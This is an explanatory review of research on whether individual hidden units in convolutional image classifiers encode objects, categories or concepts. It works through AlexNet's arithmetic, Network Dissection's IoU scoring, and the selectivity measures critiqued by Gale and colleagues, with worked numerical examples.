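# What do individual hidden units in image classifiers encode: objects, categories or concepts?

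## What would it mean for a hidden unit to encode an object, a category or a concept?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "tiger shark". Researchers have most closely examined classifiers that are convolutional neural networks, which compute these scores through a stack of layers, each made of many small computing elements called units. Designers assign a label to each unit in the last layer, but not to the hidden units, which lie between the input and the last layer. Training alone determines which pictures give a hidden unit a high or low value.

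Some hidden units activate most strongly on pictures that obviously share something, such as a lamp, a dog or a bus. Since 2014 many researchers have called such units object detectors, and others have disagreed. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what the words mean. "This is a bus unit" can mean several things, and an experiment that supports one meaning may be irrelevant to the others.

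### From pixels to class scores

Much of this research used AlexNet, a 2012 network. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes its layers in order. The input is an image of 224 × 224 pixels. The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter covers a patch of 11 × 11 pixels and moves four pixels at a time. At each position, the network multiplies the patch's pixel values by the filter's weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero (an operation called ReLU). A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives a high value where a bright area lies to the left of a dark one, and a value near zero over plain sky.

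Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work the sum for a unit with only three inputs. If the inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, the output is

max(0, 0.34 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.4 + 1.01 × 0.6) = 0.666.

Applying a filter across the whole image produces a grid of numbers called its activation map. The first layer has 96 filters and therefore 96 maps, each 55 × 55 in the version used in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014). In a convolutional layer, a "unit" is one filter together with its entire map, though Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the map a channel and use "neuron" for a single position within it.

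Later convolutional layers do the same sum on the maps of the layer before, in place of pixels. The value of unit *k* at position (*x*, *y*) is

a_k(x, y) = max(0, b_k + Σ_c Σ_(i,j) w_k,c(i, j) · a_c(x + i, y + j)),

where *c* runs over the units of the preceding layer, *i* and *j* run over the positions in the filter, *w* stands for the weights and *b* for the constant. Edges can thus combine into corners, and corners into windows or wheels. After the first, second and fifth convolutional layers AlexNet also applies max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a map. Pooling shrinks the maps and makes the response depend less on exact position.

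The fifth convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 units, each with a 13 × 13 map that pooling reduces to 6 × 6. At this depth, a single position in a map depends on a large area of the picture. In principle the area is 195 pixels wide, but Zhou and colleagues found that the part that drives the response is about 72 pixels wide on average. Either area is wide enough to include the wheels of a bus and some of the road beneath them.

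The remaining layers are fully connected ("fc"), and each of their units gives one number per image rather than a map. Each of the 4,096 units in layer fc6 computes a weighted sum of all the pooled values of conv5. Layer fc7 has another 4,096 units, and fc8 has 1,000 output units, one for each class, meaning each category the network must learn to output. The softmax function then turns the 1,000 output scores *z* into probabilities. The probability of class *i* is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes.

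Training starts from random weights. The procedure runs a labelled picture through the network, changes every weight slightly to raise the probability of the correct label, and repeats this over a million or more pictures. It never specifies what a hidden unit should respond to.

### What the labels contain

Most of the training used two collections of photographs, ImageNet and Places. The version of ImageNet that Zhou and colleagues used has 1.3 million images from 1,000 object categories. Places has 2.4 million images from 205 scene categories, such as office, restaurant or street. Each image has one label. With the same architecture, the ImageNet network ranked the correct label first for 57.4 per cent of test images, and the Places network did so for 50.0 per cent.

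An ImageNet label names an object but doesn't give its location in the picture. A photograph labelled "trolleybus" also shows tarmac, overhead wires and perhaps a row of shops, and training will strengthen the connections from units that respond to any of these if they help raise the trolleybus score. ImageNet also has no general "bus" class, only school bus, trolleybus and minibus, so training rewards the network for telling these three apart and never for recognising buses in general.

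The Places dataset labels scenes, not objects, so a bus affects training only insofar as it helps the network distinguish streets from other scenes. Zhou and colleagues chose scenes because they are made up of objects. A bedroom, for example, contains a bed, a side table and a lamp, and many of the same objects recur in other rooms, so units that respond to furniture can help a network name the room. But they help because objects are associated with particular scenes, and this association makes it hard to tell whether a unit responds to the object or the scene.

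### Four readings of "bus unit"

A unit that encodes an object, such as a bus, fires (gives a high value) at the object's pixels, whatever surrounds them. A unit that encodes a category follows the training labels, so it fires for every member of a class such as "school bus" and stays low for members of other classes. A unit that encodes context may fire for the street, and so respond to images of buses only because buses are usually on streets. A unit that encodes a concept has the broadest range, since it would fire for anything that falls under the idea of a bus, including a child's drawing.

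*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, even if it has no natural human description. Work on image classifiers has mostly used the word more narrowly, to mean a property that people can name and label in pictures, such as a colour, texture, part, object or scene.

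The table gives invented responses, on a scale from 0 to 10, for four ideal units that each fit one reading.

| What the unit encodes | School bus on a street | School bus in a showroom | Empty street | Drawing of a school bus | Trolleybus on a street |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object: any bus | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Category: the class "school bus" | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Context: streets | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
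| Concept: the idea of a bus | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The first column doesn't distinguish the four units, because they all score 9. The showroom and the empty street identify the context unit. The drawing identifies the concept unit, although a unit that responds to the outline of a bus would also pass that test. The written word "bus" would be a harder test. The trolleybus distinguishes the object unit from the category unit. For a unit to encode the object, the high values in its activation map must also lie on the bus, which a single score can't show. Even a map that meets this condition is not conclusive, because much of the surrounding road can influence a position in conv5.

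The table is different for a network trained on Places. Places has no bus class for a unit to follow, but it does have a "street" class. A unit that fires for empty streets may therefore be following a trained category, whereas in the other network it would be responding to the context in which buses appear.

Most ordinary photographs belong in the first column. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures of buses and 950 of them show the bus on a road. The context unit fires for 950 and the object unit for all 1,000, so they differ on only 50 pictures, which a researcher may never look at. Pictures of empty streets would help, but ImageNet's pictures centre on objects, so streets tend to appear as background. Drawings are even rarer in collections of photographs. To separate the readings, someone has to find or make unusual pictures, such as a bus indoors or a street with the bus removed.

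A real unit may not fit any of these rows. If a unit gave 9, 5 and 4 for the first three pictures, the bus could be contributing 5 and the street 4. This assumes that an empty showroom scores 0, which would also need checking. Calling it a bus unit would leave out the street, which accounts for nearly half of its response to the first picture. Another unit might respond to something with no everyday name, perhaps a row of bright rectangles above a dark band, which buses share with trains and some office blocks. Zhou and colleagues raise this possibility for faces. The mouth, eyes and nose are functional parts that people have words for, but the parts that matter for visual recognition may be different.

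### Response, detection and use

Even under a single reading, claims about a unit can vary greatly in strength. The weakest is that the unit responds to buses, meaning that its values are higher on average for buses than for other things. What people call selectivity is usually some measure of this difference.

Saying that the unit detects buses implies that one could rely on it, so there must be a threshold that most bus pictures exceed and most other pictures do not. Gale and colleagues treat the exact standard as a matter of terminology. A strict standard would require perfect separation. They also describe a moderate standard, which requires the unit to have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms at some threshold. Take 10,000 photographs, 100 of them of buses, and a unit that exceeds its threshold for 90 of the buses and for 495 of the other 9,900 pictures. Its recall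 (the share of buses above the threshold) is 90 per cent, and its false-positive rate (the share of other pictures above it) is 5 per cent. Its precision (the share of pictures above the threshold that show a bus) is 90 out of 585, or about 15 per cent. The unit responds strongly to buses, but it fails the moderate standard at this threshold because false alarms outnumber hits by more than five to one.

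Whether the network uses the unit to recognise buses is a separate question, which depends on how the unit affects later layers. A unit could separate buses from everything else without error and still have almost no effect on any score, because the weights on all its outgoing connections are near zero. It could also mainly raise the score for "street". The usual test is ablation, in which the experimenter sets the unit's output to zero and records what the network gets wrong. Feucht and Bau recount an experiment on a scene classifier with the VGG-16 architecture (a deeper successor to AlexNet), in which removing a single "snow" unit lowered accuracy for the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10 per cent. This is good evidence that the network used the unit to recognise ski resorts, but weaker evidence about snow, which was not one of the network's output classes.

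Barez and colleagues combine these requirements in an example from language models. They say a neuron corresponds to the concept of blue if its value is high whenever the word "blue" occurs and close to zero otherwise, and if changing that value shifts the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. Few claims about "bus units" rest on all three kinds of evidence.

### The grandmother cell and the distributed code

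Neuroscientists had argued over similar questions for decades before anyone looked inside AlexNet. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the best-known term, "grandmother cell", to a tall tale about a neurosurgeon that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. The surgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, "whether animate or stuffed", in photographs, caricatures or abstractions. After the surgeon removes them from a patient, the patient can still conceive of mothers in general but not of his own. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. Unknown to Lettvin, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967, calling the cells gnostic units.

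A grandmother cell is a neuron that responds to one complex, meaningful thing and to nothing else. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, observes that writers did not consistently distinguish a cell for *my* grandmother from a cell for *a* grandmother, a confusion close to the one between an object and a category. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, one of Gale's co-authors, defines the term more strictly, as a unit that stands for a single familiar thing and plays no direct part in representing any other (quoted in *An extension of the localist representation theory*).

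The closest candidates in the human brain seem to encode concepts. Feucht and Bau describe a neuron that fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry in costume, for drawings of her and for her written name. But *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also fired for a picture of Aniston's co-star Lisa Kudrow that did not include Aniston. A neuron that responds to what usually accompanies a person raises the same problem as the empty street.

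In the brain, too, a neuron might respond to an object without being used to recognise it. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) argues that grandmother cells play no causal role, partly because its literature search found no patient who had lost the ability to recognise just one highly familiar object. This argument is not decisive because, as Gross points out, the original idea allowed for many cells with the same response, so losing one or two might not be noticeable.

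The rival idea is a distributed code, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many entities (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986, *Distributed Representations*). A local code instead has one unit for each entity. Ten on-off units can therefore represent ten things in a local code, but they have 1,024 possible patterns in a distributed one. Hinton and colleagues put more weight on generalisation than on this larger capacity. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns, then learning that chimpanzees like onions changes connections that the gorilla pattern also uses, so the network's estimate that gorillas like onions rises without further training.

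A distributed code can still contain fairly selective units. Gross notes that even the most selective face cells in monkeys usually respond to a variety of other faces too, but more weakly. He suggests that a particular grandmother may be represented by an ensemble of cells, each of which is nearly a grandmother cell. At the other extreme, some units respond to several apparently unrelated things, and researchers now call these units polysemantic. AlexNet's designers gave its output layer a local code, with a single unit for "school bus". The hidden layers only have to pass on enough information for that unit to give the right score, and they can do this whether or not any single hidden unit represents buses.

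## Why were units called object detectors?

In 2014 Zhou and colleagues reported that many hidden units of a network trained only on scene labels respond to particular objects, and they used the term "object detectors" in their title. Three years later an overlapping group at MIT automated the naming of units and called units in more than twenty networks "detectors". The two studies used the word for different measurements, and both measurements show less than "detector" implies in everyday use.

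### Simplified pictures

The first study compared the ImageNet and Places versions of AlexNet layer by layer. Zhou and colleagues ran about 200,000 pictures through both networks, roughly half centred on objects and half showing scenes, and took the 100 pictures with the highest average activation in each layer. In the second pooling layer, 55 of the ImageNet network's top 100 were object pictures, compared with 47 for the Places network. In layer fc7, the figures were 78 and 24.

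They then tested which parts of a scene the Places network needed to classify it, using photographs from the SUN database in which people had outlined and named every object. Starting from a picture that the network classified correctly, they removed the outlined region whose loss lowered the correct class's score the least. They repeated this until the network misclassified the picture, so the last version before the mistake contained roughly the minimum that the network needed.

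For bedrooms, this minimal picture still contained the bed in 87 per cent of cases, but a wall in only 28 per cent and a window in 21 per cent. A bookcase remained in 96 per cent of the minimal pictures of bookshops, paintings in 81 per cent of those of art galleries, and a carousel in 75 per cent of those of amusement parks.

The experiment shows that the network's classification depends heavily on a few typical objects. It doesn't show that any single unit responds to them, because a pattern spread over all of conv5 could carry the same information about beds. The procedure also finds only one sufficient set of regions per picture, and there may be others.

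### Sixty regions and a name

Zhou and colleagues collected the 60 pictures that activated each unit most strongly and marked the region responsible in each picture. They showed these regions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker described the common theme in their own words, marked the pictures that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six types, from simple elements and colours to objects and scenes. To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers mixed in three pictures with strongly negative scores, which workers had to reject before submitting.

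A unit's precision was the share of its image regions that fitted the theme. In pool5 (conv5 after pooling), unit 77 was named "legs" with a precision of 96 per cent and unit 13 "lamps" with 84 per cent, so about ten of the 60 regions for unit 13 were not lamps. Precision was lower for other units, such as "pool table" at 70 per cent and "shrubs" at 54 per cent. The researchers set a threshold of 75 per cent, and about 60 per cent of the units in each layer passed it.

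In both networks, the early layers had more units for colours and simple lines, and the later layers had more for objects and scenes. The ImageNet network had more units for parts of objects, but the Places network had more for whole objects, although only ImageNet has object labels. The units were called object detectors mainly because the Places network, which was trained to classify scenes, seemed to have learned to detect objects without labels for them.

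Several units often responded to the same object. In the Places network, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, and each of the six responded to a particular kind of lamp. In the ImageNet network, whose classes include many animals, 15 units responded to dogs.

The researchers considered two explanations for why the Places network had units for some objects and not others. The first was that units form for common objects. The number of units for an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object occurs in SUN. The second was that units form for objects that help distinguish scene categories. The researchers identified the object that best distinguished each scene category from the rest, then counted the categories for which each object was the best. This count had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of units. The second explanation therefore fits better,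 though both figures are correlations over one network's units.

The researchers counted 115 of the 256 units in pool5 as not detecting objects, which leaves 141 that did. But "object" has a broad meaning here. The detected objects include sky, grass, road and street, because these are labeled in SUN as regions like any other. Someone studying bus units might call a "street" unit from this count a context unit.

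The precision score also does not penalize a name for being too general. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give the example of a unit that is active only for pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Both "pet" and "animal" fit all three pictures that activate the unit, so both names get a perfect score if only those pictures count. (They call this score recall, rather than precision as here, because they treat the name as a prediction of the unit's activity.) By the same reasoning, "light source" would score at least as well as "lamps" for unit 13, so the specificity of the name depends on the worker's choice of word, not on the score.

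In one test, Zhou and colleagues went beyond the top pictures and compared the units' active regions with the outlines in SUN. They reported the overlap (the shared area divided by the area covered by either) and the average precision, a summary of precision across all levels of recall. The bed unit did best of the eight examples they printed, with an overlap of 24.6 per cent and an average precision of 81.1 per cent. The billiard-table unit had an average precision of 42.6 per cent but an overlap of only 3.2 per cent, and the wardrobe unit had an average precision of 12.7 per cent and an overlap of 4.2 per cent. The researchers took these results as strong evidence of detection. The bed unit's scores support that conclusion strongly, but the wardrobe unit's scores are hard to reconcile with the word "detector".

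### Network Dissection

Having people name every unit becomes impractical for large networks. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced those people with a fixed set of labelled pictures and a formula. Their method measures how well each unit would outline a single concept if it were used for that purpose.

The dictionary is a dataset called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled", which combines five existing collections. It contains 1,197 concepts of six types:

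| Type of concept | Number of labels | Average number of pictures per label |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The rows add up to 1,376, presumably because some words count under more than one type. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole picture, and the others to individual pixels. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

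The method runs every Broden picture through the network and records the unit's activation map for each. It then finds the threshold T_k that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in all pictures. A conv5 map in AlexNet has 169 positions, so on average fewer than one position per picture exceeds T_k. Each unit has its own threshold, so every unit counts as active over about the same total area, however large its activations are.

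Next, the method enlarges the small map to the size of the labelled picture, filling in the values between positions by interpolation. The pixels at or above T_k form the unit's active region, M_k(x), in picture *x*. If L_c(x) is the region that Broden labels with concept *c*, the score is

IoU(k, c) = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|,

where the bars stand for the number of pixels. The numerator counts pixels that are both active and labelled, and the denominator counts pixels that are either. Both sums run over the whole dataset before the division. A picture with a lamp that the unit misses therefore adds to the denominator, and so does a picture in which the unit is active somewhere other than on a lamp.

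The worker's precision score ignored the misses. IoU (intersection over union) counts them. It is also one of only five measures out of 18 that passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' checks, which test whether a score falls when a concept's labels become too narrow or too broad. For the pet unit, IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". Passing both checks is a minimum requirement for the formula, and doesn't establish how high a unit's score should be before anyone calls it a detector.

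The score is more lenient than the formula suggests because the sums include only pictures that have at least one label of the same type as *c*. Broden's texture photographs have no object labels, so if a unit responds to both cars and chequered cloth, its responses to those photographs don't lower its "car" score.

Finally, the method names the unit after its highest-scoring concept and counts it as a detector if that score exceeds 0.04. It discards all other concepts, even those that also score above 0.04, so the name can leave out other things the unit responds to. Bau and colleagues give two examples from one layer of GoogLeNet, a 2014 network. Unit 225 was among the best matches for "dog", but the pictures that activated it most strongly included both dogs and horses. Unit 759 matched "airplane" and also responded to white ellipsoids.

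### What an overlap of 0.04 amounts to

Suppose the active region and the labelled region each cover 100 pixels and share *s* of them. Together they cover 200 − *s* pixels, so an IoU of 0.04 means that *s* / (200 − *s*) = 0.04. This makes *s* about 7.7, so only about 8 per cent of each region overlaps the other.

The regions are rarely the same size, however, because the unit's region always covers about 0.5 per cent of the pixels while concepts vary enormously. If a concept covers 5 per cent of all pixels, the overlap can't be larger than 0.5 per cent and the combined area can't be smaller than 5 per cent. The score therefore can't exceed 0.1, even if every active pixel lies on the concept. The same arithmetic gives the following limits, assuming that the unit is active over 0.5 per cent of the pixels in the pictures that count:

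| Share of all pixels that the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the active region on the concept when IoU = 0.04 | Share of the concept that is active when IoU = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 12% | 6% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% | 4% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% | 4% |

Units with the same low score can therefore differ greatly in how much of their active region falls on the concept. If the concept covers 5 per cent of the pixels, a unit at the cut-off has 42 per cent of its active region on the concept, over eight times what chance would give. If the concept covers 0.5 per cent, a unit with the same score has only about 8 per cent of its active region on the concept, though this is still far more than the 0.5 per cent that chance would give. No unit can score high enough to count as a detector for a concept that covers more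 than 12.5 per cent of the pixels.

In Network Dissection, an "object detector" is a unit whose strongest 0.5 per cent of responses overlap one labelled object with an intersection over union above 0.04, and overlap no other concept in the dictionary more. A unit can meet this definition even if most of its active region lies off the object and most of the object lies outside the active region. The definition does not depend on how many pictures of the object activate the unit, which critics with a background in signal detection later insisted on measuring.

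The name also depends on the threshold. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the first paper, Zhou, Bau and colleagues varied the active share from 0.25 to 4 per cent. At the usual threshold, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at looser thresholds the best label for both was the colour brown. They chose the usual threshold because it is strict enough to bring out such fine distinctions, and they regard the units as sensitive to paintings and horses but also, more generally, to brown.

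Part of this change is arithmetic, because a larger active region raises the maximum score that a large concept can reach. Each of Broden's 11 colours covers about 9 per cent of the pixels on average. With 0.5 per cent of pixels active, a colour of that size can score at most 0.055, but with 4 per cent active it can reach 0.44. The strict threshold therefore favours small concepts such as objects over large ones such as colours, whatever the unit responds to at moderate activations.

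Zhou, Bau and colleagues also list what the method can miss. It can't recognise a unit for something that Broden doesn't label, such as the corner of a room. A unit for the legs of wooden stools might score too low on "chair" to count as a detector, although it is more specific than any available label. The method also misses concepts that a group of units represents jointly.

### How people judged the automatic names

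Bau and colleagues checked the automatic names against human ones, using an AlexNet trained on the 205-category Places dataset. The results therefore describe a scene classifier, not the better-known ImageNet network. They asked raters whether the phrases people had written for each unit in the earlier study were valid. Raters accepted the phrase for 194 of the 256 units in conv5, and these became the "interpretable" units.

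Raters then saw 15 pictures for each interpretable unit, with the most active patches highlighted, and judged whether a given phrase described most of them. The phrase was either the human one or the automatic one, and the raters did not know which. The extended paper breaks the results for conv5 down by type:

| Type of human description | Interpretable units | Approval of human names | Approval of automatic names |
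|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |
| Part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |
| All | 194 | 91% | 71% |

Objects were the largest group, at 114 units, or 45 per cent of the layer. Automatic names did worse in the first layer, with 37 per cent approval against 82 per cent for human names, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns there.

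The overall figure of 71 per cent applies only to the 194 units that had an acceptable human name, so it corresponds to about 138 units, or 54 per cent of the layer. This selection also favoured the human names, because raters had already accepted them. Some disagreements arose because Broden's vocabulary was limited. In the ImageNet version of AlexNet, people described one conv5 unit as "animal faces", for which the closest match in Broden was "cat". In the Places version, people named a conv4 unit "windows", but its automatic label was "chequered".

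The more serious limitation is that the raters again saw only the pictures that activated the unit most strongly. Their approval suggests that a name fits the unit's strongest responses, but it can't correct errors caused by looking only at those responses, because the human names came from the same kind of evidence.

### Which networks had the most detectors

To compare networks, Bau and colleagues counted "unique detectors", the different concepts that at least one unit in the last convolutional layer matched. Fifteen units that all matched buildings would add only one to this count. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and the extended paper placed DenseNet, a later architecture, between ResNet and VGG. Networks trained on Places generally had more unique detectors than the same architectures trained on ImageNet, which agrees with the human annotations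 of 2014.

The order varied with the training set. In Bau and colleagues' full ranking, VGG comes below GoogLeNet when both are trained on ImageNet. The count of unique detectors also favours layers with more units, as the extended paper acknowledges. Dividing that count by the number of units put VGG first. Widening AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units, and simplifying the layers after it, produced many more unique detectors with almost the same accuracy, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added little.

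The training task also made a large difference to which detectors developed. Versions of AlexNet that learned without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from pictures, developed many texture detectors but few object detectors. A version that learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which is unsurprising because its input contained no colour. Bau and colleagues inferred that units come to represent whatever concepts the task requires. They also found that randomly mixing the units of conv5 removed 80 per cent of the unique detectors, so arbitrary combinations of units would not produce the same matches.

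Bau and colleagues' best examples are well above the cut-off. Their project page shows a train unit in ResNet-152 with an IoU of 0.293, and the matches for dogs, trains and aeroplanes in that network all exceed 0.15. The lower-scoring of the two VGG-16 train units shown reaches only 0.058. The same page describes interpretable units as "just a hint" that deep networks may not be completely opaque, which is a more modest claim than the word "detector" implies.

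Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) revised the method in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They raised the active share to 1 per cent, which doubles the highest possible score for large concepts, but kept the cut-off at 0.04. They also replaced the hand-labelled pictures with a separate network that outlines 1,825 concepts automatically, so any mistakes by that network now affect the scores. In a VGG-16 network trained on 365 scene categories, the 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and eight colours.

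The researchers also tested one detector, unit 150, on pictures from outside the scene dataset. Its IoU with aeroplanes was only 0.09, and the scene labels included "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" but not "aeroplane". The researchers applied a single threshold to the unit's highest value in each ImageNet picture to separate the classes "airliner" and "warplane" from the other 998. The balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of aeroplanes above the threshold and the share of other pictures below it, was 85.6 per cent. A unit can therefore outline an object poorly and still be a useful sign that the object is present. However, balanced accuracy gives the two aeroplane classes as much weight as all the other classes combined.

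## Do the detectors hold up when every image is counted?

The raters who judged units for Zhou and colleagues, and later for Bau and colleagues, saw only the pictures that activated each unit most strongly. Gale and colleagues also looked at pictures that activated the units less. They ran ImageNet's photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded how thousands of units in conv5, fc6 and fc7 responded to them. Using only these pictures favoured finding detectors, because if a unit didn't respond to a butterfly, the reason couldn't be that the network had failed to recognise it.

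They concluded that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Even the most selective units missed many members of their category, responded to many other things, or both. They also argued that two popular measures of selectivity had hidden these failures.

### Five measures of selectivity

Suppose a unit might respond to monarch butterflies, one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For a given threshold, let H be the number of monarch pictures that activate the unit above it (hits) and M the number that don't (misses). Let F be the number of other pictures that activate the unit above the threshold (false alarms) and C the number that don't (correct rejections).

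| Measure | How to calculate it | What the best score requires |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | H / (H + F), with the threshold set so that 60 pictures exceed it | All of the top 60 are butterflies |
| Recall at perfect precision | H / (H + M), with the threshold at the highest value of any other picture | Every butterfly gives a higher value than every other picture |
| Informedness | H / (H + M) + C / (C + F) − 1, at the threshold that makes this largest | Some threshold separates butterflies from everything else |
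| Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) | (μ_A − μ_B) / (μ_A + μ_B), where μ_A is the mean value for butterflies and μ_B the mean for other pictures | Other pictures all give zero |
| Localist selectivity | The lowest value for any butterfly minus the highest value for any other picture | A positive result requires that the two groups don't overlap |

The second term of informedness, C / (C + F), is specificity, which equals one minus the false-positive rate. Informedness is therefore recall minus the false-positive rate. It is 0 for a unit that exceeds the threshold at the same rate for butterflies and other pictures, and 1 for a perfect detector.

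### The monarch butterfly unit

Unit 1199 in layer fc6 looks like an excellent butterfly detector by the 2014 standard of Zhou and colleagues, who required a precision of 75 per cent. Of the 60 images that activate the unit most strongly, 59 show monarch butterflies, which gives it a precision of 98 per cent.

But the 721,536 pictures include 1,241 monarch butterflies. The top 60 contain 59 of them and one other picture, so recall at perfect precision can't exceed 59 / 1,241, or 4.8 per cent. The unit's activation is exactly zero for 72 of the butterflies and higher for many other pictures, so its localist selectivity is negative. AlexNet still classified those 72 butterflies correctly, so it can recognise at least some butterflies without the unit.

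Lowering the threshold captures more butterflies, but it also lets in far more of everything else. The unit's best informedness is 0.82, which could come from a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.08. The middle row of this table uses those values as an example:

| Pictures above the threshold | Butterflies | Other pictures | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
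| The top 60 | 59 | 1 | 4.8% | 0.0001% | 98% |
| Example with informedness of 0.82 | 1,117 | 57,624 | 90% | 8% | 1.9% |
| All with any activation | 1,169 | about 123,600 | 94% | 17% | 0.9% |

At a false-positive rate of 8 per cent, more than 57,000 of the 720,295 pictures of other things are above the threshold. There are about 580 such pictures for every butterfly, so about 98 per cent of the pictures above the threshold are not butterflies. If the unit catches just over half of the butterflies, the false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.09 per cent for hits to outnumber false alarms.

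The unit still carries useful information. In the example, it exceeds the threshold about 11 times as often for a butterfly as for another picture, which shortens the odds against a butterfly from about 580 to 1 to about 52 to 1. If three such units all exceeded their thresholds and their errors were independent, a butterfly would be more likely than not. Their errors probably aren't independent in practice, but the network has thousands of units to combine. A layer can support accurate classification even if none of its units could classify accurately alone, as one would expect of a distributed code.

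### The false-alarm figure above 99 per cent

Gale and colleagues report a false-positive rate of more than 99 per cent for this unit. The figure is easy to misread because they define the rate in the usual way but interpret it as the share of above-threshold pictures that are not butterflies.

Only their interpretation is arithmetically possible. Informedness is recall minus the false-positive rate, and recall can't exceed 1, so informedness would be below 0.01 if more than 99 per cent of non-butterflies exceeded the threshold. For the top 60 pictures, the corresponding figure is 0.02, which is 1 divided by 60, rounded, while the true false-positive rate is one in 720,295.

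The share of false alarms also depends on the threshold. Recall can't exceed 94 per cent at any threshold of zero or more, so a threshold with an informedness of 0.82 has a false-positive rate of at most about 12 per cent. Non-butterflies then make up at most 98.7 per cent of the pictures above it. A figure over 99 per cent fits the bottom row of the table instead, which counts any activation above zero. The unit is therefore inactive for more than four-fifths of the pictures without butterflies, although "99 per cent false alarms" could be misread as meaning that it responds to nearly all of them.

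### How a mean hides the misses and false alarms

CCMAS comes from *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), which adapted it from selectivity indices in neuroscience. In that paper, μ_A is the mean for the class with the highest mean activation, and μ_B is the mean across all other classes. The paper acknowledges that a unit with a little information about every class would score low. It therefore repeated its analyses with mutual information, which can capture a unit's information about several classes, and obtained similar results.

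Gale and colleagues were concerned with scores that are too high. The butterfly unit gives zero for almost 600,000 pictures of other things, and all those zeros pull μ_B down. Suppose that the roughly 123,600 other pictures that do activate the unit had the same average activation as the butterflies that activate it. Nobody could then tell the two groups of active pictures apart by their average activation. Yet μ_B would be only 0.17 times that average, because 83 per cent of the other pictures give zero, and μ_A would be 0.94 times it. CCMAS would be

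(0.94 − 0.17) / (0.94 + 0.17) = 0.69.

If the non-butterfly pictures that activate the unit did so a quarter as strongly, on average, as the butterfly pictures that activate it, the score would rise to 0.91, even though the same number of pictures would activate the unit.

Averaging over the 999 other classes can also hide a second class that activates the unit strongly. Suppose a unit's mean activation is 10 for butterflies, 10 for school buses and 0 for the remaining 998 classes. If butterflies count as the top class, μ_B is 10 / 999, or about 0.01, and the unit's CCMAS is 0.998, even though it responds just as strongly to buses.

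*Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021), by one of Gale's co-authors, examines a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. One unit had a perfect CCMAS of 1.0 but was active for only one picture. CCMAS ranks it above the unit with the network's highest informedness (0.72) and the unit with its highest precision (0.97), which both had a CCMAS of just 0.55.

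### What informedness leaves out

Gale and colleagues recommend signal-detection measures such as informedness over precision and CCMAS. Informedness counts every picture, but it gives the butterfly pictures together the same weight as all the other pictures together, however rare butterflies are. The butterfly unit can therefore have an informedness of 0.82 with a precision of 2 per cent.

One of Oikarinen and colleagues' two checks exposes this weakness by randomly deleting half of a concept's labels. The score should then fall because the labels no longer match what the unit responds to. The difference between the two means, the numerator of CCMAS, failed at least one of the checks.

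In the example above, deleting some of the butterfly labels leaves recall at about 0.90, because the unit still responds to nine-tenths of the pictures that keep their label. Its responses to the other butterflies now count as false alarms, but they add only a few hundred to 57,000, so informedness falls by less than 0.001. The F1 score, which averages precision and recall and passed both checks, halves from 0.037 to 0.019. Informedness for a rare category should therefore be reported with precision or F1.

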